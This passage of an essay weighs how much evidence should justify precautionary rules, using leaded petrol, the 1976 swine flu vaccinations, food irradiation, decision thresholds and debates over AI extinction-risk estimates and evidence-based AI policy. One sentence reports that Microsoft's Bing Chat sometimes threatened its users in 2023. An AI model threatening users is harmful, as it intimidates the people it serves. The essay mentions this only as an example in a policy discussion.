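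The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and reported after about seven months that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might produce different results and called for more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of that research. Robert Kehoe, the scientist who directed much of it, argued that people who wanted restrictions should first show actual harm. This favored the companies, because they had little reason to fund the studies most likely to show harm.

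Another problem with the 1925 investigation was that it checked adults for signs of lead poisoning, while the most serious widespread harm was probably to children's brains. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Needleman and David Gee later wrote about leaded petrol for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

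The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The exposure was therefore quite easy to reverse once governments decided to act, but the harm to people who had grown up with the lead could not be undone. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

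In 1925 the evidence against leaded petrol was stronger than theoretical evidence often is. Everyone knew that lead was a poison and that it came out of the exhaust, but not whether small doses did harm. A short delay in regulating might have been defensible if independent researchers had used it to study children near busy roads. But the United States let the use of leaded petrol grow and left the research to the companies that sold it. It also had alternatives, since people already knew that adding ethanol to petrol reduced knocking.

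### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it," President Gerald Ford said. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how he responded with a plan to vaccinate the entire country, at a cost of $135 million.

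Officials had several theories that all suggested a major epidemic was coming. One was that major epidemics came every eleven years, based on only two intervals between the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Officials also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But doctors would probably never have noticed a strain that infected a few people and died out, so the record was bound to make new strains look more dangerous than they were.

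There was some evidence against the alarm. When British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the virus caused mild disease.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December, officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The vaccinations cost federal, state and local governments more than $124 million, and the resulting lawsuits probably cost about $100 million more.

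There was a reasonable case for the programme, even for someone who thought a pandemic fairly unlikely. The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the economic cost of a similar pandemic, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 7%. At the final cost of roughly $224 million, the threshold rises to about 11%.

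But this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have let the government delay a decision it could not undo once people were vaccinated. The leading officials thought distribution would take too long, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. Still, the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea at its meeting, and several scientists who met Ford felt he had already decided.

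### The long delay to food irradiation

Hansen and Tickner also describe US restrictions on irradiating food, which people still argue about. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects and makes some foods last longer. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring among animals that ate irradiated food. The agency approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated below a certain dose was safe to eat.

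Supporters argue that the delay allowed food poisoning that irradiation would have prevented. One US Department of Agriculture analysis put the benefits at 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs. But many consumers did not want irradiated food, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illnesses, so earlier approval might have achieved less than that ratio suggests. Withdrawing permission in 1968 seems reasonable given the animal studies, but the officials' position became harder to defend as they waited to reconsider it.

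### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution say that cases like these are common. Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 supposed examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the activity had actually been regulated and scientists had since become at least 67% confident that it did not pose the suspected risk. They relied mainly on reviews by international bodies and national agencies, and sorted the cases as follows.

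| Hansen and Tickner's judgment | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation, a warning label on saccharin, and a 1971 decision to plant more maize in expectation of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed harms, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent warranted precautions.

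The count is useful, but it cannot support such a general conclusion. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, whose lists included acid rain and global warming. Finding that most of their examples were poor shows that the critics chose badly. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would need a representative set of precautionary rules.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how the unsettled cases turn out. Of the 32 cases classified as either real risks or false alarms, 4 (12.5%) were false alarms. Including the unsettled cases would raise the share to 31% if half of them proved harmless, and to 56% if all of them did. These figures assume that regulators acted in every case, which Hansen and Tickner did not require for these categories. Proving that something is harmless can take decades, so a strict test for false alarms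 will leave many of them in the unsettled group.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that even some of the risks classified as "real" were not. He was responding to an earlier version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, which he says treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that classification involves judgment, and they published their full list so that others could check it. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, was not neutral. Its *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to the precautionary principle on vested interests and on scientists who demand too much evidence.

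Disagreement about what counts as a false alarm may matter more than any individual case. Hansen and Tickner count a rule as a false alarm only if the suspected risk did not exist, but a rule can also be a mistake if the risk is real and tiny. Suppose a chemical causes one death a year and its only available replacement causes three. A ban would cause two more deaths a year, but it would not be a false alarm on their definition because the original risk was real.

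They also exclude alarms that changed behaviour without regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending it, so Hansen and Tickner classed the case as unregulated. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the scare was false and left children unprotected.

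Nuclear power shows how hard it is to measure the harm of delaying a technology. Some critics argue that excessive fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the United States from building nuclear plants and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline started earlier, for economic reasons. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear plants and cancelled nine. This is good evidence against the claim that fear alone caused the decline. But Hansen and Tickner do not estimate how many people died from the air pollution of the fossil-fuel plants that ran instead, so they cannot show that any delay due to fear was justified. The US National Academies note that cautious rules protect people only if certain assumptions hold, including that removing one hazard does not create significant new ones.

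### Why remembered cases are a biased sample

The CFC ban and leaded petrol are famous because the harms were real. Thousands of less interesting warnings have been forgotten. The European Environment Agency says the first volume of its series, published in 2001, examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm from a selection of hazards. According to Hansen and Tickner, every case in it was a real harm that people had missed. These cases can show how governments miss warnings, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right.

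A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose there have been 200 warnings about new technologies, 20 of them correct, and governments acted on half of the correct warnings and half of the incorrect ones.

| | Warnings | Cases people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Harm was real, government waited | 10 | 10 |
| Harm was real, government acted | 10 | 3 |
| Harm was not real, government acted | 90 | 4 |
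| Harm was not real, government waited | 90 | 0 |

People remember every disaster, a few successes and a few expensive mistakes, but not the 90 occasions when a government ignored a warning and nothing happened. In the remembered cases, 13 of the 17 warnings (76%) were correct, compared with 10% of all warnings. Every remembered decision to wait ended in disaster, although nine out of ten decisions to wait did no harm.

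Memory can also be biased against precaution. In the table, people have forgotten seven of the ten occasions when early action prevented real harm, because it is hard to remember a disaster that never happened. They will also overlook most of the medicines and machines that a mistaken rule kept people from inventing. Without records of these forgotten cases, we cannot tell which bias is larger.

Arguments about forecasting have the same difficulty. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy. The writers Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such cases to argue that experts can badly misjudge what is coming. *Failures in technology forecasting?* objects that their examples are few and probably unrepresentative. An expert who wrongly called something impossible is easier to remember than the many who were right.

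Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing cases at random. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compared how cautiously the two regulated risks. They collected nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks and picked 100 at random. They found no significant difference between Europe and the United States on average over the period from 1970 to 2004, although commentators who relied on prominent cases had often declared one side more cautious. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that even this sample could include only risks that someone had thought worth listing.

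Someone could do the same for technological warnings by drawing a random sample of them from the newspapers and scientific journals of, say, 1970 and finding out how many came true. Until then, we cannot use historical cases, including the tobacco and fossil-fuel companies that people often mention in debates about AI, to estimate how likely a warning about AI is to be correct. These cases are more useful for learning what can go wrong and which conditions made a good decision easier.

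### What carries over to AI

Chemists could test the mechanism of ozone loss one step at a time. Researchers can do this for some harms from AI, such as workers' loss of skill, but it is much harder for political harms, which depend on how voters respond.

Scientists could also measure ozone in the air and lead in people's blood, so they could tell whether restrictions were working. After biologists met at Asilomar, officials could relax the guidelines as laboratory work showed that the organisms were safe. But a government that restricted AI in political advertising to protect trust in elections would struggle to tell whether the rule had restored trust, so it would have little basis for tightening or lifting the rule.

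A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont was the largest. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so governments could enforce rules on them in a similar way. Enforcement works less well once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

How easily AI can be replaced depends on what it is used for. A shop that gives up personalised pricing can go back to charging everyone the same price. A clinic whose staff have forgotten the old method may have nothing to go back to, and a person who relies on a chatbot for emotional support may not be able to afford a therapist. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans is therefore a better precedent for restricting a particular use of AI than for restricting AI in general.

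Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for today's controversies. At Asilomar, the scientists who raised the alarm were doing the research themselves, and they reached agreement before an entrenched opposition could form. He sees economic self-interest as one of the obstacles in later disputes. This is a serious problem for AI, because a company could lose far more from a voluntary pause than a university laboratory lost by pausing experiments for seven months.

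The option of storing the vaccine, which nobody took in 1976, suggests a more modest approach. A government that is unsure about a harm can write a rule, train inspectors and test the rule with a few volunteers, without yet imposing it on everyone. It would lose little if the harm never appeared. As with the vaccine, this would help only if officials could put the rule into effect faster than the harm spread.

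## How strong must the evidence be before action is justified?

The swine flu vaccinations were worth their planned cost at any chance of a pandemic above about 7%. The same calculation works for any action against an uncertain harm. If the action costs C and would avert a share r of a harm H, and the harm has a probability p, the action saves p × r × H on average. It is worth taking when that exceeds C, which means when

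p > C/(rH).

The standard of evidence is the threshold probability a harm must reach before a given action against it is justified. If a rule on AI costs 1 unit and would avert half of a harm of 100 units, the threshold is 2%. A government could therefore be right to adopt the rule even if the harm will probably never happen.

The standard is so low because missing a real harm is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm costs 1, while a missed harm costs 49, the 50 the rule would have saved minus the 1 it would have cost. A government that adopts 100 such rules, each against a different harm with a 5% chance of being real, should expect about 95 false alarms, which waste 95, and five real harms, on which it gains 5 × 49 = 245. The country would be 150 better off, even though the government would have a poor record if judged by how often it was right.

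### What raises and lowers the threshold

Rules often block something useful. If the rule also prevents benefits of 9, the total loss it causes rises from 1 to 10, and the threshold for action rises from 2% to 20%.

A permanent harm lowers the threshold because the total harm, H, is larger. Suppose the harm of 100 recurs every year for ten years and can't be stopped once it starts, but one year of restriction is enough to avert half of it. H is then 1,000 (ignoring discounting), and the threshold falls back to 2%. But if the restriction stays for all ten years, either because it is still needed or because nobody manages to repeal it, the lost benefits come to 90, the full cost is 91, and the threshold is about 18%. Permanence therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only when the harm would last longer than the losses from the restriction.

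Doubts about the remedy matter as much as doubts about the harm. If the original rule has a 40% chance of working at all, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the threshold for acting rises from 2% to 5%.

Different measures against the same harm therefore need different standards. The costs here are again invented, and the harm is 100.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next milder measure above |
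|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Testing before release | 1 | 50% | 2% | 2.25% |
| Ban | 30 | 90% | 33% | 72.5% |

At a probability of 50%, the ban is worth 45 − 30 = 15, which is better than doing nothing, but testing is worth 25 − 1 = 24. Someone who defends the ban by comparing it only with inaction is requiring a probability of 33% when they should require 72.5%.

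The table probably undervalues the reporting duty, because reports also help a government estimate the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar argument by Alan Randall, that the more evidence a remedy is likely to generate, the less evidence should be needed to justify it.

### Who should weigh the errors?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious an error would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought it would be interesting to know what probability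 the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction and set off the first atomic bomb.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, such as deciding how to classify unclear observations. She recalls in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers once hoped to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, even if values influenced what scientists studied. This is difficult in, for example, a study of harmful chatbot answers, because some answers will be borderline. Researchers are more likely to miss a real danger if they count these answers as harmless, and more likely to raise a false alarm if they count them as harmful.

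Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. This is attractive for AI because the same finding may bear on several decisions. If researchers put the probability of the harm in the table at 10%, a government should require testing but not impose a ban. The number would be more useful than an announcement that the harm "is real" or "is not established".

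Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10%. This objection seems hasty, because someone can be 10% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees that Rudner's critics had a point, but argues that scientists who advise governments still have to make value judgments for practical reasons. An adviser may believe only that a probability lies "somewhere between 2% and 10%". If the minister asks for one number and will act if it is 5% or higher, the adviser's choice of number determines whether the minister acts. Reporting the whole range is more honest, but someone still has to choose its endpoints.

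Researchers usually judge it worse to report an effect that doesn't exist than to miss one that does, and they set their tests accordingly. This is sensible when a false claim could mislead other scientists for years, but a regulator may have more to fear from missing a danger. For example, a regulator worried about epidemics should not treat the biology trial's result for growing cells, which narrowly missed statistical significance, as if it showed no difference.

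Some defenders of precaution go further and recommend giving evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. The encyclopedia records the objection that this would distort people's beliefs in the long run. The extra weight would also count the seriousness of the harm twice, because a serious harm already has a large H and therefore a low threshold. If the best estimate is 1% and the threshold is 2%, raising the estimate to 3% leads to a rule that does more harm than good.

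### The weak and strong precautionary principles

Governments and campaigners have tried to define the standard of evidence. The best-known attempt is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

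This is a weak form of the precautionary principle. It forbids governments to require certainty before acting, but it does not specify whether a probability of 2% or 50% is enough.

In 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, agreed on a stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* says that people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes. The threats need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not limit precautions to cost-effective ones. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

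*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) calls the weak form of the precautionary principle sensible. Sunstein later also called it trivial, saying that everyone already complies with it. But the weak form rules out arguments like Robert Kehoe's demand for proof of harm from leaded petrol.

A regulator that moves the burden of proof onto a company can set a standard lower than proof of perfect safety. The encyclopedia describes Alessandra Arcuri's argument that moving the burden gives companies a reason to study their products, whereas a company that may sell anything until someone else proves it harmful might prefer not to investigate. That is a good argument for making AI developers run tests. It works less well for a harm such as the decline of trust in politics, which no single developer could study properly. If developers bore the burden of proof for that kind of harm, the regulator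 could block a product for lack of evidence that nobody could provide.

### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no guidance because it ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Every option, including regulation, creates some risk to health or the environment, so if a threat of harm is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid regulating that activity. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to versions that apply only to catastrophes, since it is always possible that the precaution itself will lead to a catastrophe.

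Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry more about what a new technology might damage than about what they would miss without it. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A chatbot that gives someone terrible advice will make the news, but a patient whom AI could have diagnosed earlier probably won't.

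The losses from delay can be permanent too. For example, a hypothetical AI tool for reading cancer scans would save 100 lives a year but may have a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. A one-year trial would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Waiting for the trial would mean 100 deaths that the tool could have prevented, so the trial saves lives on balance only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 100/(0.8 × 1,000), or 12.5%. Deaths are irreversible whether or not the health service waits, so irreversibility is not a reason to prefer either choice.

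Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. He distinguishes two narrower meanings. One concerns option value, the value of keeping future choices open, and the other concerns losses that differ in kind from ordinary ones, such as the loss of something unique. People who appeal to irreversibility in debates about AI should specify which meaning they intend. Delaying a useful product by a year permanently forfeits that year's benefits, but it usually leaves people free to choose differently the next year.

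Sunstein supports some forms of precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay to keep their options open, and another for catastrophes, under which they give special attention to the worst case.

Defenders of the strong form reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The encyclopedia supports the second point with the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, but a collection of missed harms cannot show how often inaction is more dangerous than action. The first point is stronger, but it helps only when the precaution is not itself severely dangerous.

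### Gardiner's rule for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner responded in 2006 with a version of the precautionary principle restricted to certain catastrophes. It uses the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a poor rule in general. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. It does so even if the bad result has a probability of only 1%, in which case the first option pays 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only when four conditions hold:

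1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they fear are realistic.

House insurance is his everyday example. A halt to all advanced AI fits the conditions badly. Many people care a great deal about the medical treatments AI might help discover, so the second condition fails for them. A halt might also leave people without a tool they needed against another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so it guarantees less than it seems to. The conditions fit better when a company considers whether to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the company withholds the weights but still lets customers use the model, they lose some freedom but keep most of the benefits.

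Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), objects that Gardiner's conditions apply to easy decisions. Nearly everyone would accept a precaution that requires little sacrifice and reliably prevents a possible catastrophe, whatever rule they follow. The conditions then offer little guidance for harder cases, where the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might not work.

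In such cases, different cautious rules can give opposite advice. The encyclopedia retells an example by Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. People can either do nothing or add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Experts disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

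| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one in the same column. Adding iron acetate falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7, so under this rule they should treat the lake. Supporters have defended both rules as versions of the precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner on related grounds, arguing that no single decision rule or formula can capture what precaution means.

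Gardiner's fourth condition raises the problem of how to tell whether a catastrophe is realistic. Hopster, also a philosopher, notes that several supporters of precaution demand some minimum plausibility, so that people need not prepare for every imaginable disaster. One of them calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version that treats a scientifically plausible mechanism for a catastrophe as enough to justify severe restrictions. That standard would make early regulation of AI too easy to justify, since plausible mechanisms are easy to find, including for harms that the regulation might cause.

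### Steel's proportionality

Steel also accepts that a precaution may itself be dangerous, and he thinks proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency, can solve the problem. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle someone uses to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

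The rule "if there is some evidence that an AI product could cost lives, ban it" fails the consistency test for the cancer tool, because there is also some evidence that a ban would cost lives. A company might propose running the tool alongside human doctors for a year, with the doctors making every decision. A rule that required this would pass if there is no evidence that it would cost lives. If there is such evidence, Steel would have regulators demand stronger evidence before acting, until the rule no longer prohibits the remedy it requires.

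He combines proportionality with a requirement that officials not use uncertainty as a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. This stops them from raising the standard of evidence until no warning could meet it.

The consistency test is useful because it requires people to apply the same standard to a harm and to its remedy, but it does not always settle which option to choose when both risks are serious. If the product has a 30% chance of killing 1,000 people and the ban has a 25% chance of killing 10,000, a rule of acting on any risk of death above 28% would pass the test and support the ban. On average, the ban would kill 2,500 people and save at most 300. Steel could rule this out by setting a different safety target, but choosing the right target requires comparing the sizes of the risks, as the threshold formula does.

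Rules with fixed cut-offs can also let small risks add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of catastrophe below 1%, and ten companies each release a product with an independent risk of 0.9%. Every product passes, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.6%. A rule with no cut-off would be no better, because the slightest increase in the risk of a catastrophe could then outweigh any benefit. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* gives a formal argument that versions of the principle which treat some catastrophic risks as acceptable violate reasonable conditions on how to choose between risky policies.

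### When nobody can trust the probability

The threshold formula requires a probability to compare with the threshold, and it is doubtful that anyone has one for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify an estimate, and that all three fail for this risk.

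Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, but forecasters have no past case similar enough to extinction from AI. Some have used the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, but these tell us little about whether people could lose control of a highly capable AI.

They could also derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can calculate how much dust an impact would throw up. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

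That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record in other forecasts, was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

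They also argue that we can't use past performance to find out which forecasters to trust. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of them was better from their overall scores on a common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

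Forecasting records can reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny probabilities, although overall scores hide it because most of the forecasts concern ordinary events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events that are really one in a million, she should expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only about 0.004%, so her exaggeration would be easy to detect. The harder problem is that a good record on earthquakes and bank failures might not carry over to AI.

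Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They dismiss surveys that simply average researchers' opinions. Acemoglu and Lensman took their probability of disaster from this kind of survey.

They conclude that a government owes people a justification they could reasonably accept when it limits their freedom, and that a risk estimate without a method does not provide one. They would therefore reject restrictions on AI development and support policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

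### What follows from refusing to estimate

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which people can assign a probability to anything. This misses their point. They largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and object only to basing policy on these particular numbers. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that objection more directly, arguing that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. (She worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website.)

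A reader raises a more serious difficulty in a comment under the essay, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The reader also asks why governments should look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, without checking that they also help if it is high. Requiring policies to help even when the risk is negligible does seem too strict. House insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, but it can be sensible for someone who doesn't know the exact risk.

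A government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to act. If it understands the 2% rule from the first example and rejects that rule, it is acting as if the harm's probability were below 2%. It may be right, but it needs some reason to think so.

Being unsure of a probability is also no reason to treat it as zero. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure should use their average, about 5%, in the threshold formula. But Narayanan and Kapoor's worry is most convincing here, because the geometric mean, another common way to combine such estimates, gives about 0.3%. The choice between these methods determines whether the 2% rule is justified, and that choice isn't based on any observation of AI.

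These estimates also leave unclear what forecasters expect people to do about the danger. A forecaster might put the risk at 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI, but at 4% if they do not. A minister who read the 1% as a reason not to regulate would have misunderstood it. The threshold formula needs two figures that published estimates of extinction risk often omit: the risk without the measure, and the share of that risk the measure would remove.

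Still, rough numbers can sometimes separate easy decisions from hard ones. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, the deaths of 300 million Americans with 40 years left each would be a loss of $3,000 trillion. A hypothetical $10 billion inspection programme that removed 1% of the risk would then have a threshold of 0.03%, while a hypothetical $5 trillion pause in AI development that removed 10% of the risk would have a threshold of 1.7%.

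The inspections pass on the median estimate of either the AI experts or the superforecasters, although the two estimates differ by a factor of about eight. The pause passes only on the experts' estimate. So governments may not have to settle who is right before they adopt a cheap measure, but the dispute matters a great deal for a measure as expensive as a pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the 1% and 10% are guesses too. If the inspections removed only 0.01% of the risk, their threshold would be 3.3%, which is higher than both medians, so the inspections would not be justified. The government would therefore need evidence that inspectors can find dangerous faults, which would be much easier to collect than evidence about extinction.

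The calculation also fails if H includes all the people who might ever live, because H then becomes so large that almost any policy with a tiny chance of preventing extinction seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is. But H is just as large for policies that might backfire. A pause could remove some of the risk, or could add to it by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. Whether the pause is justified then depends on which effect is larger, and the size of H doesn't determine that.

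## Which rules make sense while the evidence is thin?

Even if a government cannot tell whether a pause in AI development would reduce the danger or increase it, it can still choose among much milder measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents or to let outsiders test their models. People who agree that AI needs some rules still disagree about which rules should come before there is good evidence of harm.

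### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to limit the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* words the first danger better, warning that early action can entrench measures that don't work. Rules can become entrenched just as technologies can. A useless rule does little damage if the government repeals it a year later, but much more if inspectors, lawyers and established companies come to depend on it.

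The strength of the evidence varies by risk. The 2026 edition describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common these harms are. The evidence on biological weapons is much less direct. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

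Several people who disagree about AI policy contributed to the 2026 edition. Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers, and the writers included Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Stephen Casper of MIT. The edition recommends no particular policy, so they could work on a shared account of the evidence without agreeing on what governments should do about it.

### The demand for evidence

In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

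The threshold formula broadly supports this, except where the harm would be very large or permanent.

Others have asked for evidence before any new rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understood the risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems.

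Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Some effects are much easier to measure than others. For instance, checking whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group is fairly simple, but detecting subtler associations in its language is harder.

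New kinds of failure also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 0.9^9, or about 39%.

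Companies also hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it.

Casper and colleagues also note that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action next to a 2024 letter on AI from members of Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong for AI, because an honest sceptic and a company trying to delay regulation can use the same words. A better test is whether they support measures that would produce the evidence they say is missing.

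Bommasani and colleagues do fairly well on this test. Their 2024 article called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in any of these. Casper and colleagues also found that five of its seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not list. That is a reason to read it more carefully, but its argument about highly committal policy should be judged on its merits.

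In a later article in *Science* (2025), Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. This brings the two camps close to agreement on measures that impose little burden, though they may still disagree about how much evidence a burdensome one requires.

### Rules that produce evidence

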